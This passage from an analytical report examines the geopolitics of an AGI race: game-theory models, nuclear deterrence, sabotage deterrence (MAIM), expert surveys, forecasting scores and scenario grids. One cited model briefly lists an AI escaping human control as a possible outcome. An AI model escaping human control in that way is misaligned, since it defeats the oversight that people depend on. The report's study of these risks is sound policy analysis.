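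Abraham and colleagues' own model has two countries, each of which either races or proceeds cautiously. The one that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If only one races, the cautious one still wins with probability x, which is less than a half. If either races, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.3. The expected payoffs are:

| | If the cost of racing is 1 | If the cost of racing is 2 |
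|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one races | 6.6 for the racer, 3.4 for the other | 5.6 for the racer, 2.4 for the other |
| Both race | 5 each | 4 each |

When the cost c is 1, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual caution. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. When c is 2, a country that expects its rival to be cautious does better by being cautious too, so the problem becomes whether each country trusts the other to be cautious. The change happens at c = (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 1.6 here.

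This result depends heavily on the assumption that the countries lose c if either of them races, even if the cautious one builds the AGI. If they lost it only when the racer won, a lone racer would expect 6.2 in the right-hand column instead of 5.6. Racing would again beat caution, and the prisoner's dilemma would return. Whether caution is stable can therefore depend on whether the danger comes from the finished AI or from the race itself, for instance through a military crisis.

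When the countries choose a policy and stick to it for many rounds, caution is stable if it brings enough extra benefit in the years before AGI arrives. To offset a loss of 1, the benefit must be nine times larger if AGI has a 50 per cent chance of arriving in each round than if it has a 10 per cent chance. A forecast that AGI is imminent can therefore undermine caution even if nobody changes their mind about AGI's dangers.

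*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China can cooperate or sabotage each other. Cooperation would bring the most growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes matters worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because players who value the future can often sustain cooperation by threatening to punish cheating. Perhaps the threat stops working if one breakthrough could end the contest. The model leaves room for cooperation, in this case to stop dangerous AI from spreading, only when Root adds catastrophic risks that build up for both countries. That result depends on both governments taking the shared risk seriously.

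*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (2025) predicts bleaker outcomes. It assumes that access to the best AI will overwhelmingly decide which states prevail, and that once AI does most AI research, the leader's advantage can only grow. Under these assumptions, the race ends in a war between superpowers, a decisive strategic advantage for one of them, or an AI that escapes human control. Smaller powers can do little except side with a superpower, and they have no protection against it even if it wins. If AI progress stalls before AI can automate AI research, the outcomes are much harder to predict.

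The argument that a lagging state would attack in desperation depends almost entirely on the assumption that a lead can only grow. If leads can fade, as they do in some runs of Sytsma's model, the lagging state has a good reason to wait.

The models also differ on whether openness makes a race safer. In *Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development*, laggards attack when they can see or predict the leader's progress, because they then know that waiting will weaken their position. But in the model by Abraham and colleagues, countries can sustain caution only if each can check that the other isn't racing. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Kreps thinks a long period of ambiguity is the main danger and that a faster, more transparent race might be safer, while Brundage replies that fast competition makes developers cut corners. Some of this conflict disappears if we distinguish evidence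 that the leader is keeping to a limit, which reassures rivals, from evidence that it is about to win, which does not.

Chips might help reassure rival states about how AI is being used. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a proposed processor that would sit alongside an AI chip and let others verify how people had used the chip. Rivals would have to trust the factory, so inspectors would take apart randomly chosen chips. If they examined one in every 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 tampered-with chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest that blocs that don't trust each other could each build overlapping parts of the device.

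*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons to show that states can face different incentives when building a technology and when using it. If building the weapons lowers a state's payoff by 1, and a state that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival, the states face a prisoner's dilemma and both build. But each may still prefer not to use the weapons as long as the other holds back. AI could likewise lead states to race to build systems but refrain from using them against each other.

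### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

If the leader could destroy its rivals' nuclear weapons, second place might really be worth close to 0. AI might help the leader do this by combining satellite images, sonar and intercepted signals to find submarines and mobile launchers, breaking into the systems that pass on launch orders, and guiding interceptors towards any missiles that survived.

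These methods needn't be perfect individually. Suppose that a country has 100 nuclear weapons, that an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, and that the attacker's defences stop 90 per cent of the rest. The chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.995^100, or 39 per cent. If both figures rose to 99 per cent, the chance would fall to 1 per cent. The strongest reason to worry is that two improvements that look modest separately could together turn a suicidal attack into a gamble that a reckless leader might take.

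Fearon, whose chapter in the same collection defends nuclear deterrence, thinks this is unlikely. Nobody could test the whole operation in advance, so the attacker couldn't know that the figures were 99 per cent. If there were a one-in-five chance that the plan failed altogether, perhaps because the attacker had misunderstood the enemy's launch procedures, the overall risk of nuclear retaliation would be about 21 per cent. Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would also have to perform as planned on the same day. Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument that combining so much uncertain sensor data may be impossible for any computer if the other side uses enough decoys.

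The defender can also respond, often without advanced AI of its own. Fearon lists keeping nuclear command systems off outside networks, choosing routes at random and adding decoys. Countries could even move missile submarines into large lakes such as Superior or Baikal, out of reach of enemy anti-submarine forces. A state could bypass its enemy's improved missile defences entirely, for example with a nuclear-powered torpedo, which Russia has worked on, or by smuggling a small bomb into enemy territory in advance. Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields, which suggests that such smuggling is hard to prevent.

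Some of these countermeasures create new dangers. A missile that ignores all signals after launch can't be hacked, but nobody can call it back, and a bomb hidden abroad could be found or stolen. Countermeasures also take time, so a state that discovered a serious weakness during a crisis might not be able to repair it before deciding whether to fire. Brundage warns that a state that believed its deterrent was about to fail could feel forced to strike first. Fearon accepts that mutual fear in a crisis is a real risk, but he considers a planned disarming attack improbable.

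Fearon's argument is more persuasive for large, varied arsenals than for small ones. The chance of destroying 100 weapons falls sharply if each attempt can fail separately, but a single flaw in the launch system could disable them all at once. He replies that they would probably be disabled only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender fixed the flaw. A country with a few missiles and one command centre would have less time to fix it.

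If Fearon is right, a country with nuclear weapons can fall behind, become much poorer than the leader, and still be very hard to conquer. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make invading it extremely dangerous. Second place is then worth well above 0 to China, Russia or the United States, and leaders who believe this have less reason to start a preventive war. But nuclear weapons don't protect a country's share of world output.

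### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. Because each state expects this, none makes the attempt.

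*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates two claims that people often confuse. The descriptive claim is that China will sabotage an American superintelligence project rather than lose its power to it, and that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The normative claim is that governments should strengthen this deterrence so that both countries develop superintelligence slowly and together, a policy someone could think reckless even if they accept the prediction.

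The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A nuclear power retaliates after an obvious attack, while a state planning sabotage has to act before its rival succeeds, on evidence that may be poor. Its intelligence service would know far less than METR's researchers did at Anthropic, and even they remained uncertain. The state might therefore sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

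The credibility of threats to sabotage is another problem. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* doubts that states would carry out attacks that could lead to war, and favours mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. The opposite worry is that a state that is behind would find sabotage too attractive. Mueller, drawing on Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, compares this to giving up a rook to take a queen in chess. If each country wrecks the other's AI programme, the one that was behind loses less, so the threat of retaliation in kind may not deter it.

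Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons, whoever is ahead. This would lower s, the chance in the earlier formula that an attack works, and so conflicts with MAIM, which requires each side's projects to remain vulnerable. Lowering s seems safer if national leaders often misjudge how close their rivals are to dominance, but it also gives up the main restraint on a state that really is about to dominate the others.

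### Rival responses and the running question

The 8 per cent suggested earlier for the second condition, that one state gets on course for more than half of world output, didn't allow for sabotage or war. If there is a one-in-eight chance that an attack would stop a state that would otherwise get on course, the figure falls to 7 per cent.

Once a leader was on course for half of world output, rivals would have less time but could still make a difference. Suppose the leader is growing 27 log points a year faster than everyone else and is heading for exactly half in 2045. If sabotage removed that advantage for 18 months, its share in 2045 would be 40 per cent. Rivals would only have to delay the leader past the date in the question. A forecaster might put the chance of a serious attempt at 40 per cent and the chance that it succeeds at 50 per cent, which leaves an 80 per cent chance that the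 third condition holds. Both inputs are guesses. The chance of success should be much lower if the leader passes half well before 2045 or has spread its data centres widely, and higher if a few large sites do most of its computing.

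## Asking experts and weighing their record

Forecasters can ask experts whether a rival would attack a data centre or how soon it could copy a new technology. Two American think tanks surveyed hundreds of foreign-policy experts about AI and world order in 2025 and 2026. Nobody can score their answers until the mid-2030s, but researchers have scored some long-range forecasts from the 1980s and 1990s, and the results give some idea of which expert answers deserve weight.

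### What experts expected in 2025 and 2026

The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, reports a survey of more than 350 experts in fields such as AI, security studies and law. They rated, on a scale from 0 to 100, how concentrated the ability to build the most advanced AI would be in 2035. Forty-six per cent expected it to stay with two or three actors, and 54 per cent expected it to spread to dozens of states and other organisations. Only 10 per cent chose a number between 40 and 60.

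The experts agreed much more about governance. They used a second slider to rate how coherent AI governance would be, and the median answer was 29 out of 100, with over 80 per cent of answers below 50.

A separate Council on Foreign Relations article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, suggests that experts split over concentration because they hold incompatible views of the technology. Some think better AI will keep requiring more data and computing power, which few can afford. Others expect breakthroughs that make leading models small and cheap. If this explanation is right, the foreign-policy experts are mostly disagreeing about computer science, where their expertise gives them no particular advantage.

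The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* (2026) surveyed 447 people from 72 countries in late 2025 about the world ten years later. Fifty-eight per cent expected AGI by 2036, under a demanding definition: AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task". The same share expected China to be the leading economic power, against 33 per cent for the United States, but nearly three-quarters expected the United States to lead militarily. Only 7 per cent thought the United States would dominate the world overall, and 4 per cent thought China would. The rest expected two blocs or several centres of power.

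### What the percentages mean

The share of experts who expect something is not a probability, and the same share can correspond to very different average probabilities. Suppose the 58 per cent who expected AGI by 2036 each thought it 55 per cent likely, and the other 42 per cent each thought it 10 per cent likely. The average probability would be 36 per cent. If the first group thought it 95 per cent likely and the second 45 per cent, the average would be 74 per cent.

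The sliders also don't separate the outcome an expert expected from how sure the expert was. An expert who chose 20 might have been fairly sure of a moderately concentrated world, or might have thought extreme concentration likely without being sure. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that the respondents were humble about their predictions, which suggests that the extreme answers describe the outcome they expected rather than their confidence in it. If so, averaging the answers would be a mistake, because the average would describe a half-concentrated world that hardly anyone expected.

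The definitions also don't cover a world in which ten actors can build frontier AI, since ten is neither "two to three" nor "dozens". It isn't clear what counts as an actor, either. In 2026 more than three companies were building models at or near the frontier, but most of them were in two countries. An expert who expected that to continue could have put the slider at either end.

"Economic power" is just as ambiguous. China already leads at purchasing power parity, so some respondents may have predicted something that had already happened. At market exchange rates, the prediction looks doubtful. In *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026), the web version of the survey report, the Atlantic Council's own economists Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin call the respondents "very likely wrong". They calculate that China would overtake the United States in 2041 if both kept growing at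 their 2025 rates. To overtake it between 2026 and 2036 without favorable changes in prices or the exchange rate, China would have to grow about 4.2 log points a year faster than the United States, compared with 2.2 percentage points faster in 2024.

Lipsky and Yin also report that Bloomberg Economics, which before 2020 expected China to overtake the United States by the early 2030s, pushed the date back to the mid-2040s in 2023. Survey respondents who had not updated their opinion since 2019 would give much the same answer as the 58 per cent did.

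### Who answered

The Atlantic Council surveyed people from its own network. About half were American, about three-quarters were men, and about three-quarters were over 50. A random sample of this size (447 people) would usually have a margin of error of about 5 points, but that margin doesn't account for differences between the views of people who know a Washington think tank and those of equally qualified people who don't. Just under a fifth of respondents came from poorer countries, and they rated China's future power higher than the others did, so a different mix would have changed the result.

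The mix of respondents can't explain the largest swing between editions of the Atlantic Council's survey. *Welcome to 2035* (2025) surveyed 357 people in late 2024, just under 55 per cent of them American, and found that 52 per cent expected nobody to use a nuclear weapon in the next ten years. A year later, 78 per cent expected this. The American share changed by only about five points, which couldn't produce a 26-point change by itself, and the change is far too large to be chance.

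The two ten-year periods also overlap by about nine years, so a careful forecaster would need dramatic news to change the estimate that much. Amy Woolf, a nuclear specialist who comments on the results, suggests that respondents had become less worried about Russia using a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. Slight changes in the wording of some questions may also have contributed. If the change in opinion was real, many respondents were basing their forecasts for the next decade on their feelings about the past few months.

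### Whether the answers fit together

The published totals give a partial picture of what respondents who expected AGI by 2036 thought it would do to world order. Of all respondents, 58 per cent expected AGI by then, and only 11 per cent expected either the United States or China to dominate. Even if all of that 11 per cent also expected AGI, another 47 per cent expected AGI but not dominance by either country. So at least four in five of those who expected AGI didn't expect either country to dominate by 2036.

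This could be a considered view, because AGI that arrived in 2035 would have had only a year to change anything, and some respondents may expect it to spread quickly. But they may also have answered the AGI and world-order questions without considering what one implied for the other. Researchers could find out by asking the same people how likely a dominant power would be if AGI arrived by 2030, and how likely if it didn't arrive at all.

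Experts have failed to connect related questions before. In 1997, the forecasters Tetlock and colleagues studied estimated the likelihood of various countries getting nuclear weapons and of nuclear war. The two sets of estimates were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.15. The 2025 respondents showed a similar pattern, with 85 per cent expecting at least one more country to get nuclear weapons and 78 per cent expecting nobody to use one.

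The Council on Foreign Relations asked experts some questions about what would follow from particular events. More than 65 per cent of them thought that a major release of an open frontier model would spread capability, and 53 per cent thought that a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate it. These answers are useful for deciding in advance how to react to news, but they aren't evidence that the events are likely. An expert who thinks a serious AI accident would bring governments together may also think no such accident will happen.

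### Forecasts that came due after 25 years

The best evidence on long-range political forecasts comes from a small side project. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to become a declared nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same for a slightly different list and also estimated the chance of border changes and secessions in 40 cases. Four of the 1988 forecasters specialised in nuclear weapons. Of the 1997 forecasters, 11 specialised in nuclear weapons and nine in borders or secession.

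Tetlock and colleagues scored the answers with the *Brier score*, which for a single forecast is:

(f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Someone who said 90 per cent would score 0.01 if the event happened and 0.81 if it didn't, and someone who always said 50 per cent would score 0.25 every time. The averages were:

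| | Nuclear, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years | Borders, 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Always predict the base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Non-specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |

The base rates in the second row were calculated from the outcomes, so nobody could have known them in advance. The forecasters still beat them, except on nuclear weapons over five years. Specialists did no better than other well-educated forecasters on borders, but they did better on nuclear weapons over every time span. On the 25-year nuclear questions, specialists gave an average probability of 72 per cent to the countries that went on to declare themselves nuclear powers and 9 per cent to the others, while non-specialists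 gave 52 and 13 per cent.

Studying nuclear proliferation for a living did not lead the specialists to predict it everywhere. When they gave a probability above 50 per cent, they were wrong 23 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the non-specialists.

The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. Only three countries on the nuclear lists changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. The statistical test that favours the specialists treats 126 combinations of country, starting year and time period as separate observations. But a forecaster who was right about North Korea over ten years was very likely to be right over 25, so the number of independent observations is much smaller. The forecasters also spent only about a minute on each country and could only choose round figures such as 0, 10 or 20 per cent. Sixty-five per cent of their answers were zero.

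### Why expertise helped with one question and not the other

In *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a reply to critics, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues adopt an explanation from the political scientist Daniel Treisman, who argues that expertise is most useful when events have regular causes that are not obvious to everyone. To build a nuclear bomb, for example, a country needs particular materials and skills, and its leaders need a reason to want one, so a specialist can check for each of these. But borders change for so many local reasons that understanding Sudan may not help much in forecasting what happens in Ukraine.

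Etel Solingen, another of the critics, suggests that non-specialists relied on a simple theory in which any country with a dangerous neighbour and enough money eventually builds a bomb. The country-by-country averages partly support her. Non-specialists gave Japan and South Korea a 10 per cent chance each of building one within 25 years and Saudi Arabia 14 per cent, while specialists gave them 5, 5 and 6. Specialists' estimates weren't lower for every country, though, as they gave Iran 52 per cent and non-specialists gave it 46. Specialists seem to have paid more attention to what holds countries back, such as sanctions and domestic politics.

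Some questions about AI resemble the nuclear ones. Whether a country can train a leading model depends on chips, electricity, money and skilled staff, all of which specialists can check. Whether a government would sabotage a rival's data centre is more like a border question, because it depends on particular leaders in a particular crisis. Forecasters could reasonably give chip specialists extra weight on the first question and treat all well-informed people about equally on the second.

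The comparison is limited because nuclear specialists in 1988 could study more than forty years of evidence from countries that had built the bomb, tried to, or decided against it, whereas nobody has watched a country acquire AGI. If a cheaper training method made chips less important, a specialist's checklist would be out of date, and she might be slower than an outsider to notice.

### Predictions of many nuclear powers

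Forecasts of how many countries would have nuclear weapons have mostly been too high. Tetlock and colleagues contrast the nine nuclear-armed states of 2023 with President Kennedy's 1963 projection of 25 or more. But Kennedy spoke only of a possible world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear states in the 1970s, while arguing for a treaty to ban nuclear tests. He was warning of what would happen if diplomacy failed, so the small number of nuclear states today doesn't prove him wrong. Still, anyone who treated his warning as the most likely outcome would have been badly wrong.

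In the 2025 survey, respondents who expected more nuclear states could name several. Two-thirds named Iran, 53 per cent Saudi Arabia, 47 per cent South Korea and 37 per cent Japan. With Turkey, Germany, Poland and Taiwan included, they named almost three countries each on average. Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, an average of 1.25 a decade, and no other country has done so since North Korea's first test in 2006.

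The respondents may still be right. Their answers partly reflect doubts about whether the United States would defend its allies, and those doubts are stronger than they were in 1997. But the record is a reason to discount the list, especially the rich American allies on it, which journalists and officials have described as potential nuclear powers for decades.

People similarly argue that AI will be decisive, so every capable country will have to build its own, and dozens will. Countries that could have built a bomb but didn't had alternatives, such as relying on an ally. Many countries could likewise rent AI instead of training it. Specialists who understood why countries held back made better nuclear forecasts than people who considered only whether countries had the motive and means to build a bomb.

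### Two scoring rules for technology

Kott and Perconti found that forecasters in the 1990s had been quite good at predicting the military technology of 2020. Ten senior scientists working for the US Army judged 81 forecasts from five sources, one of which was a novel. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely right. By contrast, Fye and colleagues (2013), whom they cite, found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had succeeded.

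Much of this difference could come from the rules. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as a success if it existed anywhere in the world by 2020, even if it had appeared in 2001. Fye and colleagues required it to appear close to the predicted year, within 30 per cent of the length of the forecast on either side. For a forecast made in 1995 about 2020, that means between mid-2012 and mid-2027:

| The technology appears in | Right if it only has to exist by 2020 | Right if it has to appear within 30 per cent |
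|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Yes | No |
| 2017 | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | No | Yes |
| 2035 | No | No |

Suppose that, of 100 forecast technologies, 60 appeared before mid-2012, 16 appeared between then and 2020, and 24 still hadn't appeared by mid-2027. The first rule would count the first two groups as correct, giving a score of 76 per cent. The second would count only the middle group, giving 16 per cent. The two studies also used different forecasts. Kott and Perconti examined only those looking more than 20 years ahead, which Fye and colleagues left out.

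Either rule can be right, depending on what the forecast is for. An army deciding what to research may only need to know that a technology is coming, but a government that has to finish an arms control treaty before AI can find missile submarines needs to know when. The running question is whether AI able to do most remote work will exist by 2035. A forecaster who expected it in 2034 would get full credit if it arrived in 2028, even though she had badly misjudged how much time other countries had to respond.

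Several choices raise the score of 0.76. Kott and Perconti dropped forecasts that were too vague to judge, and they had no measure of how hard the remaining ones were. One easy forecast, from 1996, was that a cruise missile would be stealthy, although the US Air Force had received stealthy cruise missiles several years earlier. They also couldn't count technologies that nobody in their sources had predicted. They call this the more profound limitation, and it matters because an army can lose a war to a weapon it didn't foresee, even if its other predictions come true.

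The scores for different kinds of technology are more informative, since the same people scored all the forecasts by the same rule. The 38 forecasts about information, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, while the 43 about physical things, such as guns, armour and vehicles, averaged 0.65. Forecasts about weapons that fire directly at a visible target scored lowest, at 0.50, partly because the forecasters contradicted one another. One forecaster predicted lasers and electromagnetic guns on aircraft, and another predicted that neither would be available, so at most half of those four forecasts could be right.

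Richard Albright found a similar gap in an earlier study of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000. About 80 per cent of the forecasts about computers and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. He suggested that computing had been getting steadily better and cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters had a trend to extend. This supports using trends to forecast the first condition in the running question. The support is weaker for the second condition, because outgrowing the rest of the world takes robots, factories and power stations, and forecasters have done worse in those areas.

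### What old forecasts leave out

In a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser examined how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more and concluded that old forecasts could teach him little. Most were vague and gave no probabilities, which makes them hard to score. A forecaster who is right half the time has done well if she was 50 per cent confident in each prediction, but very badly if she was 90 per cent confident. Few studies compared the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as extending a trend line, so forecasters could look skilled just because the questions were easy. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the best-known exercises had gone back to check the results, which suggests that the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

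The two recent surveys repeat some of these faults. Their published results give shares of respondents and slider positions, not probabilities that could be scored with the Brier formula. The Atlantic Council says that its central purpose is to provoke deeper thinking, and that foresight is about preparing for many possible futures instead of predicting one. The survey may achieve that purpose even if most of its respondents turn out to be wrong. But respondents lose nothing by giving careless answers, which matters to anyone who wants to use the survey as a forecast.

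### The case for ignoring long-range forecasts

Tetlock and colleagues describe a group they call radical sceptics, who argue that history depends on accidents too small to measure, such as a missed meeting or a misread order, and that the consequences of these accidents grow with time. On this view, what a forecaster knows today is no help in predicting events 25 years out. The sceptics attribute any group's success to luck, because a researcher who compares enough groups on enough topics will always find one that does well.

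Sceptics have good grounds for discounting the nuclear result. The researchers deliberately chose variables that change slowly, the period was fairly calm, and specialists showed no advantage on the border questions, which were more numerous. A single event could also have reversed another finding. In 1997 nuclear specialists put the chance of nuclear war within ten years at 5 per cent, and the others put it at 13 per cent. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. Nobody knows how close the world came to such a war, but if one had broken out before 2007, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average score of 0.85 against the others' 0.73 over the ten- and 25-year forecasts.

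The reply is that luck doesn't explain the whole pattern. The specialists kept their lead on nuclear proliferation when the researchers set aside easy cases such as Sweden and Brazil, when they treated Iran as having built a bomb, and even when they did the same for Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya. To give the specialists no extra weight at all, sceptics would have to be certain that nothing the specialists knew in 1997 still mattered in 2022. But North Korea had a weapons programme and a strong motive in 1997, and still had both when it tested a bomb nine years later.

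Sceptics and their opponents can each explain away almost any result, so Tetlock and colleagues want both sides to make bets before the next study. Suppose sceptics give a 10 per cent chance that specialists will have a clear advantage in forecasts of over 25 years, and their opponents give 50 per cent. An observer who starts out thinking each side equally likely to be right should give the opponents an 83 per cent chance of being right if the advantage appears, and the sceptics a 64 per cent chance if it doesn't. This bet would take at least 25 years to settle.

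AI strengthens the sceptics' case in one respect. The better forecasters in the study gave estimates closer to what a constant yearly risk would imply, which worked because conditions were stable enough between 1997 and 2022. Tetlock and colleagues warn that such forecasters may do worse than others when the underlying rates suddenly change, and transformative AI could change many of those rates at once. But predicting that it will is also a long-range forecast, so a consistent sceptic should doubt that too.

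### Weighting the answers

A forecaster should give extra weight to an expert who has a good record on similar questions over a similar period. If there is no such record, the forecaster can ask whether the outcome depends on a few known requirements, as building a bomb does, and whether the expert knows more than others about them. A job title alone is a poor reason to give extra weight. For example, a specialist in Chinese politics is not especially likely to be right about whether AI will keep needing more chips.

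She should then look at why the experts disagree. When they have the same information and differ only because of random error, averaging removes much of it. Tetlock and colleagues found that averages beat the typical individual at every time horizon and helped most with 25-year forecasts, where a simple average did slightly better than a more elaborate method. When experts differ because their premises are incompatible, it is better to make a separate forecast for each premise and then weight the forecasts.

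A *logarithmic score* suits rare events better than the Brier score. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Suppose one forecaster gives the running question 1 per cent, another gives it 7 per cent, and the answer turns out to be yes. Their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.86, which makes them look about equally bad, but their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 2.7. Anyone choosing experts to warn about disasters should use the logarithmic score, because it penalises experts much more for dismissing something that then occurs. The Brier score does little to discourage them from rounding small risks down to nothing.

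A forecaster can use the Council on Foreign Relations survey in this way for the second condition, that one state gets on course for more than half of world output. The estimate so far is 7 per cent. Suppose it would be 11 per cent if two or three actors could build frontier AI in 2035, and 3 per cent if dozens could. Treating the experts' 46 to 54 split as a rough probability gives 0.46 × 11 + 0.54 × 3, or 6.7 per cent, which is almost unchanged. Giving concentration two-thirds of the weight would raise the estimate only to 8 per cent, and giving it one-third would lower the estimate to 6. The result depends more on the 11 and the 3, which are guesses, than on the split.

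## Building scenarios and running games

When experts disagree because their premises are incompatible, a forecaster has to work out what each premise would lead to. She can write *scenarios*, which are consistent accounts of how events could go, or run games in which people play governments and companies. Both methods help people find consequences they had missed and test plans against more than one future, but neither provides probabilities.

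Suppose a middle-sized country plans to rent AI from American companies instead of building its own. The plan works if several companies compete for its business and fails if the United States bans foreign sales. The country's government can see this from two short scenarios without knowing how likely a ban is, and can start looking at open models as a fallback. It needs to estimate that likelihood only when it decides how much to spend on the fallback.

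The oil company Shell made scenarios popular in business. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) credits scenario planning with helping Shell do much better than its competitors in the 1973 oil crisis. But people remember this case because it went well, and nobody has counted the firms whose scenarios failed to anticipate the crises they faced.

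### Choosing the axes

The simplest way to build scenarios is to pick two uncertainties, give each two possible values and write stories for the combinations. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) presents its scenarios this way. In them, AI progress is either fast, because AI automates AI research, or gradual. Development is either centralised under one dominant actor or spread among several. The five main stories, each with two endings, are a plateau, a world run by a few big companies, a diplomatic settlement, an arms race and a take-off.

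The two axes are only a way of presenting the set. The Centre for Future Generations began with nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, and whether at least 20 countries have agreed to a binding limit on AI development. There are 512 possible combinations of answers. The Centre discarded those that seemed inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, and merged the rest into about ten stories. Four exclusions it describes would alone cut the 512 combinations to 210.

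Some of these exclusions matter for the running question. The researchers left out worlds in which powerful open models spread without large-scale misuse, because misuse matters more to policymakers and "not because it is unlikely". In such a world many countries could run good AI, and perhaps no state would come close to producing half of world output. The researchers also ruled out combining a clear front-runner with a narrow American lead over China, unless there was an international agreement. They define a front-runner as a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow American lead as one of less than a year. An American front-runner couldn't have a narrow lead, but a Chinese front-runner would leave the United States with no lead, which is literally less than a year. Read that way, the rule excludes worlds in which China is a year ahead and there is no international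 agreement.

The centre chose not to assign likelihoods to its scenarios, but one of its main conclusions is that scenarios without disruption are unlikely. The scenarios can't support this, because the researchers picked them partly to provoke thought. The conclusion has to rest on separate evidence about what AI can already do.

Putting dates in a scenario lets forecasters discard it later if events contradict it. In the plateau scenario, investment has dried up and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. But by then Anthropic's spending on computing was quadrupling each year, and Epoch's capability index was still rising at its usual pace. Forecasters can discard that version of the plateau, but not one that begins in 2029.

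Adding a third question produces a grid of assumptions. Jake Sullivan, the American national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built one for *Foreign Affairs* in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the website Kritik Bakış republished. They consider whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether breakthroughs are hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier or waiting to imitate. This gives eight worlds:

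| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Main advice for Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Mobilise as for a space race, with the tightest possible export controls |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, go at a safer pace and reassure other countries |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Prepare defences for a world in which many actors have it |
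| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences or block others |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Keep up research and export controls, and push adoption |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad, since controls help less |
| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as with 5G phone networks |

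Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worlds where the United States is most exposed. Export controls, for example, are valuable in World Five but could backfire in World Seven, where China can quickly copy American advances anyway. A government unsure which of these two worlds it was in might prefer controls it could lift quickly.

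The eight worlds need not be equally likely, even though the table gives each one an equal row, because the three answers depend on one another. Suppose superintelligence is 50 per cent likely, and China races with a probability of 90 per cent if it is coming and 30 per cent if it isn't. Worlds One and Three together then have a 45 per cent chance, and Worlds Two and Four only 5 per cent. World Two also might not last. Sullivan and Feldman expect China would start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence.

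The grid includes only one rival and is meant to advise only one government. A version for India or Germany would need a question about whether the United States would keep selling access to its AI. Sullivan and Feldman defer to a later version the question of whether superintelligence would be beneficial or dangerous. For the running question, one state could most easily come to produce more than half of world output in Worlds One and Two, where copying is hard. But the grid has no axis for how fast economies grow, and the earlier estimate depended most on that.

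### Assumptions and signposts

In *assumption-based planning*, a method that RAND published in 1993, planners list the assumptions behind a plan and identify which could fail. They then choose *signposts*, observable events that would show an assumption failing. Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) drew on this method to write eight futures for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They drafted the futures from existing literature, tested them in interviews with 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them.

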